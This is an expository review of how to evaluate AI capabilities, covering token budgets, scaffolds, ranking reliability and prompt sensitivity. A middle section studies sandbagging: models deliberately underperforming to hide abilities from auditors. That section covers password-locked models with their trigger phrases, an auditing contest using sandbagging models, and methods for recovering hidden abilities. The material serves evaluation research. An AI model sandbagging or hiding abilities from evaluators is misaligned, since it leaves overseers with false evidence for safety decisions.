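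### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

For 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task. Tokens roughly followed a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Tasks varied too much around this trend for it to predict how many tokens an individual task will need. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and billions for a week's work, which would be considerably steeper growth.

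Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour of human work. With a budget of 2.5 million, it can finish a one-hour task and still have tokens left to correct mistakes, but it cannot finish a four-hour task, however capable it is. Its success rate will fall as tasks get longer, just as it would if the long tasks were too difficult, so evaluators cannot tell from the score alone which is the cause. No model completed AISI's 32-step cyber task, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens.

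The token budget therefore strongly affects time horizons. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models in its analysis, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

For models released over the past year, the trend over time was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the trend is exponential, that would shorten a ten-month doubling time to a little over six months.

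The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the test. AISI had also warned that, without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate horizons. It kept the low limit to compare models over time, while acknowledging that this understated their abilities. That is a reasonable choice for a long-running series, but the resulting growth rate may depend on the budget.

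### Reading a capability curve

A capability curve shows how the success rate changes with the token budget. Testers can draw one by giving each run a large budget and recording how many tokens the model had used when it first solved the task, rather than repeating the test at every budget. The success rate at 5 million tokens is then the share of runs that had succeeded by that point.

This method assumes that a model would work the same way under a smaller budget. If the scaffold shows the model how many tokens remain, as METR's does, a model with a smaller budget may work faster and do better than the curve suggests. METR also looks for a sudden rise at the very end of the curve, which may mean that the agent was running out of tokens and submitted whatever it had.

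If the score is still rising where the test stops, it is a lower bound on what the model can do with that scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues check this over the last doubling of the budget, and treat growth as weak if it is less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget (about 0.3 points per doubling). Suppose a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 46% at 10 million. Its score is growing by about 20 points per tenfold increase, so the 46% is clearly a lower bound. If it had scored 45.9% at 5 million, the rate would be about 0.3 points per tenfold increase, and the growth would count as weak.

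Such a strict threshold requires a lot of data. The study had only 12 FrontierMath problems and 60 runs per model in each feedback condition, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, more than five times the threshold. The curves also cannot fall, because a later failure never cancels an earlier success. On a small benchmark, one lucky late success can make a curve look as if it is still rising.

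A curve can flatten before the model reaches its limit. A cap on steps or a full context window can stop every run at about the same point, long before the token budget runs out, so testers should check why the failed runs ended. In McFadyen and colleagues' no-feedback condition, at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating an answer. More tokens would probably not have helped those runs, though a different scaffold might have. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, 34% of runs used up the budget.

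Even when a model's score is still rising with its token budget, a larger budget may add little. METR saw no clear plateau for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code at 8 million tokens, so it ran the test again with 32 million. The estimated time horizon barely changed. By contrast, GPT-5.5 always solved five of AISI's six longest cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens, and when AISI removed the limit, the model always solved the sixth too. The only reliable way to find out whether a larger budget would help is to run at least part of the test with a much larger one.

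Readers often cannot make this check on other people's results. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources, including developers' reports and leaderboards, for their seven benchmarks, and 42 did not state a token limit. Without a limit or a curve, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### How much the scaffold changes a score

Several studies have found large differences between scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five models 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace planned for each model to attempt every question three times with each of three scaffolds. The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

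This 28-point difference leaves out runs that failed because of a software incompatibility with Anthropic's service. These failures mainly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds, and counting the failed runs as wrong reduces the difference to 14 points. The scaffolds also had different tools: ReAct had to operate a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two had nearly the same estimated advantage over ReAct for Opus, so the tools may explain much of the gap. Starace had also turned off the models' reasoning modes to save money, which may have made separate planning more useful than it would normally be.

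*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports an even larger gap ("harness" is another word for scaffold). On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of problems with a scaffold built for software work and 34% with a general one. For o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the gap was nearly 48 points. These results show how much of a model's ability a poorly suited scaffold can hide, but they offer little evidence about the choice between two good ones.

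In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used programming scaffolds, then reran many of the same combinations with nothing changed, a control that most earlier studies lacked. They found that no scaffold was consistently best. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. On a larger set of easier tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons.

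METR found much the same with time horizons. Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI develop for their own models, did no better than METR's general scaffolds. When METR resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. In a 2024 experiment with GPT-4, METR had also found only a small gain from better scaffolding once a model was well trained. One possible reason is that programmers use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

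Liu and Han did find some real differences between scaffolds, but they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it did not let the model continue when an answer reached the length limit. This is a spurious failure in METR's sense. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led one of the other scaffolds by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. Connecting a scaffold badly to the benchmark can lower its score far more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

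Some evidence suggests that stronger models depend less on their scaffold, but testers cannot assume that a strong model will do well in every scaffold. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that elaborate scaffolds add less for stronger models on software tasks. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and technical tasks, and the models with higher average scores tended to vary less between scaffolds. The gap between best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. On Starace's harder questions, however, Opus 4.7 was the strongest Anthropic model and had the largest gap of all.

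A sensible approach is to try at least two scaffolds, fix any technical faults and rerun one combination unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. If testers report the best of several scores, luck will inflate the result. They can avoid this by choosing the scaffold using the development set, before the final test.

Too much help from the scaffold or its tools can also spoil a test. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, the agents downloaded the official fix in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked the internet. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. Claude and Kimi, two leading models, both scored 97.5, but a simple script without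 an AI model scored 96.8. The scorer also checked only the form of the data, not whether it was correct. After Zhang and colleagues left decisions about retries, duplicates and submission to the models and corrected the scoring, results for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

A buyer may care less about the exact score than about which model is better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied how dependable such rankings are, using about 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks. It measured reliability as the share of variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked.

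Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models, depending on the benchmark. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which product to use even if it doesn't reliably show which model is better.

More tasks do not solve this problem. The reliability of a model ranking is

*R* = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *E*/(*ts*)),

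where *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *T* is the variance from models suiting different tasks, *S* is the variance from models suiting different scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining variance. The test has *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. As *t* grows, the terms with *T* and *E* disappear, but *S*/*s* stays the same. If *M* and *S* are equal, two scaffolds limit reliability to 0.67 however many tasks the test has, while four would raise the limit to 0.8. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would add no more than 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates themselves are uncertain.

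*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) supports Hardy and colleagues' finding that rankings of complete systems are reliable, but it does not show that rankings of models are. Ndzomga used results on a subset of tasks to predict how agents would do on a full benchmark, including agents whose scaffolds were not in the data used to choose the tasks. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.92, although predictions of the exact scores were much worse. Each agent was a model together with its scaffold, and Ndzomga did not put the same models into a second scaffold and rank them again.

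Liu and Han provide more direct evidence. They ran four models on the larger task set in all three scaffolds, and the models finished in the same order each time. Those models were mostly far apart, with scores from around 70% to around 94%. Yao and colleagues tested models that were closer together. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven scaffolds, but Kimi-K3 came ninth of ten in Claude Code and tied for third in OpenCode. Each combination was run only once, so chance may explain some of the variation. Rankings tend to stay the same across scaffolds when the differences between models are large compared with the effects of the scaffold, but a lead of two or three points in a single scaffold is weak evidence that one model is better.

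### How much effort is realistic

The right amount of effort for a ceiling claim depends on whom the claim covers. AISI distinguishes malicious users by their technical skill, their knowledge of the subject and the computing resources they can afford. A claim that no novice could get dangerous help from a model requires less effort from testers than a claim that no well-funded group could. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of a capability curve are useful, since the low end shows what a person with few resources could do and the high end shows what a wealthy organisation could do.

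Large token budgets often cost less than their size suggests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a test that stops at 10 million would miss successes that many individuals could afford. Testers pay much more than a single user because they need to run many tasks several times each.

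Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. The cost per success is high when the token budget for each run is so small that almost every run fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget that minimizes it is a good guide to what an economical user would spend, but a determined attacker may be willing to spend far more.

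A more serious objection to oracle feedback is that it tells the model when it is wrong, which users often can't do. Someone who asks a difficult medical question, for example, usually has no way to know which of five answers is correct. On HLE, resubmission added 25.2 points with oracle feedback but only 9.3 without it.

The objection is weaker when a user can check the result, such as a computer-checked proof or a program with good tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks. But a user's own software tests may be less thorough than the benchmark's.

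The no-feedback condition was also more generous than ordinary use, because it counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and did not fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro. Pass@k has the same problem, because it assumes somebody can recognise the successful attempt. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so users with such a selector may get part of the benefit.

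## Using extra training to reveal hidden abilities

A model may not show an ability it has, even with good tools and a large token budget. A prompt changes what the model reads but not its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. If earlier training made weak answers likely for nearly every prompt a tester would try, testers may never find a prompt that works, even if one exists.

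Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, changes the model's weights directly. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on demonstrations (questions with good answers), and each step makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, which needs no written answers, the model makes many attempts, a program or judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Either method can make a strong answer the default, even if nobody knows which prompt would have produced it.

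In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) call a capability hidden if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the testers do not know which one. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a translation test.

### Sandbagging and other causes of low scores

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, distinguish it from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. A sandbagging model has an ability but strategically withholds it in some contexts, such as evaluations, while a model that lacks the ability would fail in every context. A model that refuses does so openly, so a tester can see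 the refusal in the transcript. A model that makes too little effort may stop early or skip a check, but it is not aiming for a low score.

METR already deals with refusals and careless work when it sorts failed runs. Sandbagging is harder to find because a deliberate mistake can look just like an honest one.

A developer could train a model to underperform to deceive auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions from regulators. A developer could also make a model underperform by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may only suppress it. Models can also underperform on their own initiative, and some have done so in controlled experiments without being told to.

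### Password-locked models

Researchers can judge an elicitation method only if they know what the model is hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. They fine-tuned each model to give strong answers when the password was present and to imitate a much weaker model's answers when it was absent.

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the researchers inserted a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish." This taught the model to respond to one particular sentence and not to any odd addition. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password. A convenient measure of success is

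recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

The locked models came from the DeepSeek and Mistral families and date from early 2024 or before. They had about 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is tiny by current standards. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

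On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Training on mathematics problems from one category or level of difficulty also unlocked performance on the others, even when each category had its own password.

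Poor demonstrations worked less well, however many there were. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. On the code explanations, even good reference answers left a large gap between the locked model's scores with and without the password. The gap closed when the demonstrations came from a model that the locked model could imitate easily. An evaluator whose experts are weaker than the model may therefore still underestimate it.

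Reinforcement learning could make the model better than the available demonstrations, but only if the model sometimes succeeded by itself. In one version, the researchers collected 640 answers per round, trained the model on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability on programming and code explanations. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a very weak one and rarely found a correct answer. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 640 attempts yield about six successes to learn from, but if it succeeds 0.01% of the time, there is a 94% chance that they yield none.

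*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for recovering hidden abilities in models such as Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the earlier paper found that prompting and fine-tuning both worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal state as it runs, failed on both tasks.

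### Results on newer models

Later studies mostly confirm that fine-tuning works on locked models, though less reliably than the first results suggested. They used open models from 2024 and 2025, which are also some way behind the current frontier.

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested elicitation in a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers made from Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on most tests, and Oak only on cyber tasks that required tools. Both imitated a much smaller Llama model when they sandbagged. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made them.

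The blue team first spent 160 person-hours, mainly reading transcripts and trying prompts, and judged one model in five correctly. It concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Prompts were misleading because they also raised the scores of harmless models, some by more than Cedar's.

Training was much more effective. The blue team repeatedly trained Cedar on one correct solution written by a stronger Claude model, and Cedar then exceeded its password score on the tasks the team tried. The team ran out of time to train Oak on a cyber task, but a later analysis showed that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. Because the team kept whichever stage of training gave the largest gain on the test, luck may have inflated the results somewhat.

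Other kinds of training did not help. When the blue team trained models to stop refusing harmful requests, refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the other tests generally fell too. Adding random noise to the weights was also unreliable. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% on tasks where it was not.

Le and colleagues locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on average; above 100%, the trained model scored higher than it had with the password. Noise recovered 3% at most. Their own method recovered 94% to 101% without changing the weights. It finds an internal signal that differs between honest and sandbagging answers and sets that signal to its honest value. Adding a fixed amount to the signal often fails because the ability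 returns only once the signal crosses a threshold. The method needs access to the model's internal state and a few examples of honest behaviour, which a tester may not have.

Fine-tuning failed on one of Le and colleagues' models, which they had given a defence called circuit breaking. No method they tried on it recovered more than 19%. On a similar model released with *The Elicitation Game*, Le and colleagues' own method seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the choice of answer letter. But the model's written answers were often incoherent, and coherent recovery was only 35%. Testers should therefore read what a retrained model writes as well as count its correct answer letters.

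Niyigaba and colleagues found much more variation. They instructed four models to underperform on MMLU, then tried to recover the ability by putting five worked examples in the prompt, writing the start of the model's answer, or fine-tuning on a few demonstrations.

| Model | Accuracy when sandbagging | Five examples in prompt | Answer started for the model | Fine-tuning (average and spread of five runs) |
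|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 31% | 68% ± 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 68% | 64% ± 19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 42% | 62% ± 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 28% | 74% ± 12 |

Fine-tuning had the best average for three of the models, but prompting did better for Qwen, and a single unlucky training run could have missed much of Qwen's ability. Llama's fine-tuning figure is for LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. On two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, five examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51% accuracy, while full fine-tuning averaged 28% and 18%. Part of the reason may be that the demonstrations came from MMLU, while the models had apparently learned to hide knowledge relevant to weapons.

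These results support trying both prompting and training, and repeating the training several times. As with scaffolds, testers should use a development set to choose the best version before they run the final test.

Success on locked models is also limited evidence that extra training can reveal other hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models to give strong answers whenever the password was present, which may have kept those answers unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment with models that had learned the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data. An ability that nobody hid on purpose, and that the model has never had reason to use, may take even more data to reveal. A model might also learn to resist such training.

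### Did the training reveal the ability or teach it?

Researchers know that a password-locked model had the ability before fine-tuning, but when an ordinary model scores higher after fine-tuning, the training could have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. Researchers cannot tell which from the score before training, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without that ability may both score no better than chance.

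Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure how much the model had to learn. They begin with its loss on each example, a measure of how much the correct answer surprised it. In bits, the loss is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to that answer, so a probability of one half costs one bit. The excess description length, or EDL, is

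EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L* is the fully trained model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, so each has a loss of 2 bits, and both are at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. If the first model's loss drops to 0.2 bits after one example and stays there, its EDL is 1.8 bits. If the second model's loss falls at a steady rate over all 1,000 examples, its EDL is about 900 bits. Both end with the same loss, but the first model probably had the ability already, while the second probably had to learn it.

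*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model already knew. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited the number of parameters that could change, which left very little room for new knowledge. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

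Evaluators can apply the same reasoning without calculating EDL, most simply by using very few demonstrations and plotting the score against their number. A large jump after one or two examples suggests that the model already had the ability, while a slow rise over thousands suggests that the training taught it. The jump is weaker evidence if one example could contain the whole solution. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, one demonstration of noughts and crosses brought most models close to a perfect score, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. A quick gain can also come from learning the required answer format.

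Another control is to train on one task and test on an unrelated one, so that the demonstrations cannot supply the knowledge being tested. After training on one science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on cyber tasks. But a single programming example raised a harmless reference model's score by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, so a gain does not prove sandbagging. The lack of a gain does not prove inability either, since Oak, which sandbagged only on cyber tasks, hardly improved on them after training on anything else.

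Evaluators can also train a model on answers no better than its own. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with answers from the weak model, and accuracy rose slightly on two of four tasks. Those answers could not have taught the model to do better, so such a gain points to an ability it already had.

Another check is to give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If it improves as much as the tested model, the demonstrations probably taught the task or its format. If it hardly improves, it is more likely that the tested model already had the ability, although a stronger model may simply learn faster. The two models should therefore be as similar as possible in size and general skill. Taylor and colleagues used a small Llama model as their trusted reference, but harmless models differed so much in how they responded to prompts and training that it was a poor guide to which gains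 were suspicious.

Training sometimes reveals a hidden ability and also raises the score for other reasons. Training on one cyber demonstration raised Oak's score by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 points came from something besides the deliberately hidden ability, such as correcting ordinary weak elicitation or new learning. Treating the full gain as a measure of sandbagging would have greatly overstated the sandbagging.

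For a ceiling claim, the amount of training often matters more than whether it revealed an ability or taught it. If ten examples make a model dangerous and its users can train it, they can obtain the ability either way. Evaluators should therefore report the number and source of the demonstrations with the score. Whether the ability was already there matters more when users cannot change the weights, or when the evaluator wants to claim that a model is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove any sandbagging, because in their experiments this was easier than proving it was there.

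### When to use extra training

The case for extra training is strongest when a developer plans to release a model's weights or let customers fine-tune it. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in cyber attacks and in biology, where it could browse the web. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the resulting versions still performed worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published review.

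Training is also worthwhile for a closed model when a release decision depends on the claim that it lacks a dangerous ability, particularly if its score is oddly low compared with its results on similar tasks. Testers should still give the trained model tools and a large token budget, because training does not replace them. Training may be impractical when nobody can write good demonstrations or judge the answers, as with open-ended research. Training a reasoning model on another model's demonstrations may disrupt its normal reasoning and lower its score.

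Prompting is enough once it has produced a verified success that settles the question. It may also be enough when users cannot train the model, testers see no sign of suppressed ability, and a mistake would have modest consequences. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version willing to help with any request, as more convenient than fine-tuning because testers can use the same version for many tests, whereas fine-tuning requires new training for each ability.

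Evaluators should not use results from a fine-tuned copy to support claims about the released model's reliability or everyday behaviour, because the copy may succeed more often or refuse less.

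## Varying the wording, format and framing of a task

To learn how a released model behaves in everyday use, testers have to keep its weights fixed and vary its input. People ask for the same thing in many ways, and a model may handle one wording well and another badly even if a person would see no difference in meaning.

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from all the text before it, and any detail of that text can be evidence about what comes next. In the training text, a neatly printed exam question usually comes before a correct answer, a misspelled forum question may come before a guess, and a question full of medical jargon tends to come before a technical reply. The order of the options, the requested answer format and the apparent speaker are also evidence. Two prompts with the same meaning are still different texts, and this training does not guarantee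 that the model will give each answer the same probability after both.

A small shift in probability is most likely to change a model's answer when the top options are almost equally probable. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 52% and the wrong one 48%, and always picks the more probable. If an extra line break moves 5 points from the right option to the wrong one, the answer changes. The same shift would not change the answer to a question where the right option has 95%.

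Developers later train models to follow instructions phrased in many ways, which weakens these effects. But they also train models to be more careful with some requests and some users, so wording can also affect a response by changing how careful the model is. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, concludes that the later ones depend less on carefully chosen examples in the prompt but can still be sensitive to phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools.

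### From 76 points to single figures

Early measurements found large effects. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts that contained worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 points between formats. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another, so a test in one fixed format could favour a model by accident. Larger models were also affected. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

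The effects on newer models are smaller. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both now several releases old. For each type of change, the study took the largest fall in accuracy on each benchmark and averaged these falls. By this measure, changes to individual words, such as typos and odd spacing, lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Opus and 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrasing lowered it by only 0.4 points for Opus but 5.7 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its normal setting. However, step-by-step reasoning helped Opus only a little, reducing its average loss from word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

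The paraphrases may have been too easy because GPT-4o wrote them. Language models tend to turn untidy questions into standard prose, which other models may handle more easily than the messages people type.

Even modest effects can change a ranking. Among the six open models in the study, a single type of change altered the order in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into two parts,

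*V* = *V*(question) + *V*(wording),

where *V*(question) reflects some questions being harder than others, and *V*(wording) reflects the same question being right in one version and wrong in another. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each version ran only once and some answers may have changed by chance.

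A model's overall score can be stable even when wording accounts for a large share of the variance in whether individual answers are correct. Suppose a model always answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and answers each of the other ten correctly in half of the wordings. Its average is 95%, and wording accounts for 53% of the variance. If the model gets five of those ten right in every wording, but not always the same five, it will score 95% each time.

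### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Many older studies compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, or searched its output for an exact pattern, instead of reading its written answer. If a new prompt leads the model to write "the second one" instead of "B", a rigid scorer may mark a correct answer wrong.

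The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers both with the usual rules and with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the small open model Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual rules. The standard deviation was 28 points under those rules and half a point with the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 with the rules to 0.92 with the judge.

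A scoring program can also keep rankings stable without a language model as judge. On the MATH benchmark, the usual program already recognised equivalent forms of an expression, and rankings were about as stable with it as with the judge.

Some sensitivity to wording remains even with good scoring. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Random sampling does not explain these changes, because the researchers had turned it off. The averages stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A steady average is good enough for a leaderboard, but a user who asks a question in only one wording may still get the wrong answer.

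A judge can also be sensitive to how its instructions are worded. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 language-model judges 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions. They also repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself without any rewording. Compared with this baseline, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, but by only 6 points when they decided whether a statement was true. The effects were even smaller and less certain on two other tasks, choosing the more relevant passage and choosing the better response.

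Judging was easier in *Flaw or Artifact?*, because the judges could compare each answer with a key. Even with a key, though, a judge's verdicts may depend on how its prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording the judge's prompt changed models' rank positions in 43% of comparisons on SQuAD v2, a reading test scored for correctness, but in none on MTBench, which scores the quality of dialogue.

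### Multiple choice and open-ended answers

Switching a question from multiple-choice to open-ended changes the task more than rewording it does. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied how such changes affect safety scores. The main study has 60,112 scored evaluations of six models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Its four benchmarks cover social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), refusals (XSTest with OR-Bench) and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

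The comparison of formats comes from a smaller experiment, with 4,400 responses from five of the models. Each model answered the same 220 questions with and without a list of options. The general-knowledge test MMLU and a few factual questions about AI served as comparisons unrelated to safety.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of answers that resist it) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
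| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The safety scores were about 5 to 20 points higher without options, while the MMLU score was lower. One possible reason is that a list of options shows the model the sycophantic answer in the sycophancy test and the correct answer in MMLU. After conversion, at least three of the 50 MMLU questions still mistakenly referred to options the model could no longer see. Without those three, the MMLU gap in direct use shrank from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

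The format also changed which model resisted sycophancy most often. GPT-5.2 led in the multiple-choice version (57%, against 42% for Opus), and Opus led in the open-ended version (75%, against 60% for GPT-5.2). A buyer who saw only one version would not know that the ranking depended on the format.

The table mixes the effect of format with the effect of scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge could have produced part of the gain. The difference on facts about AI was tiny, but this is weak evidence against a lenient judge, since there were only ten such questions and the 95% interval ran from −16 to +15 points.

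### A scaffold that removed the options

In the main study, each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. A simple ReAct loop and a scaffold with a critic that reviewed the answer each lowered the pooled safety rate by only 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%, which is about one extra failure in every 14 questions.

In map-reduce, the model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each separately and then combines the answers. When Gringras recorded 150 such runs, half of the original questions contained visible option markers, but at most 4% of the smaller questions did. In the final step, the model still had the whole question with its options, but it had to work from answers written without them.

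To test whether the missing options mattered, Gringras put them back into every smaller question on 200 bias and truthfulness items. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The missing options probably explain much of the loss for at least some models. Gringras also told the models to consider the options, so this instruction may have contributed to the recovery.

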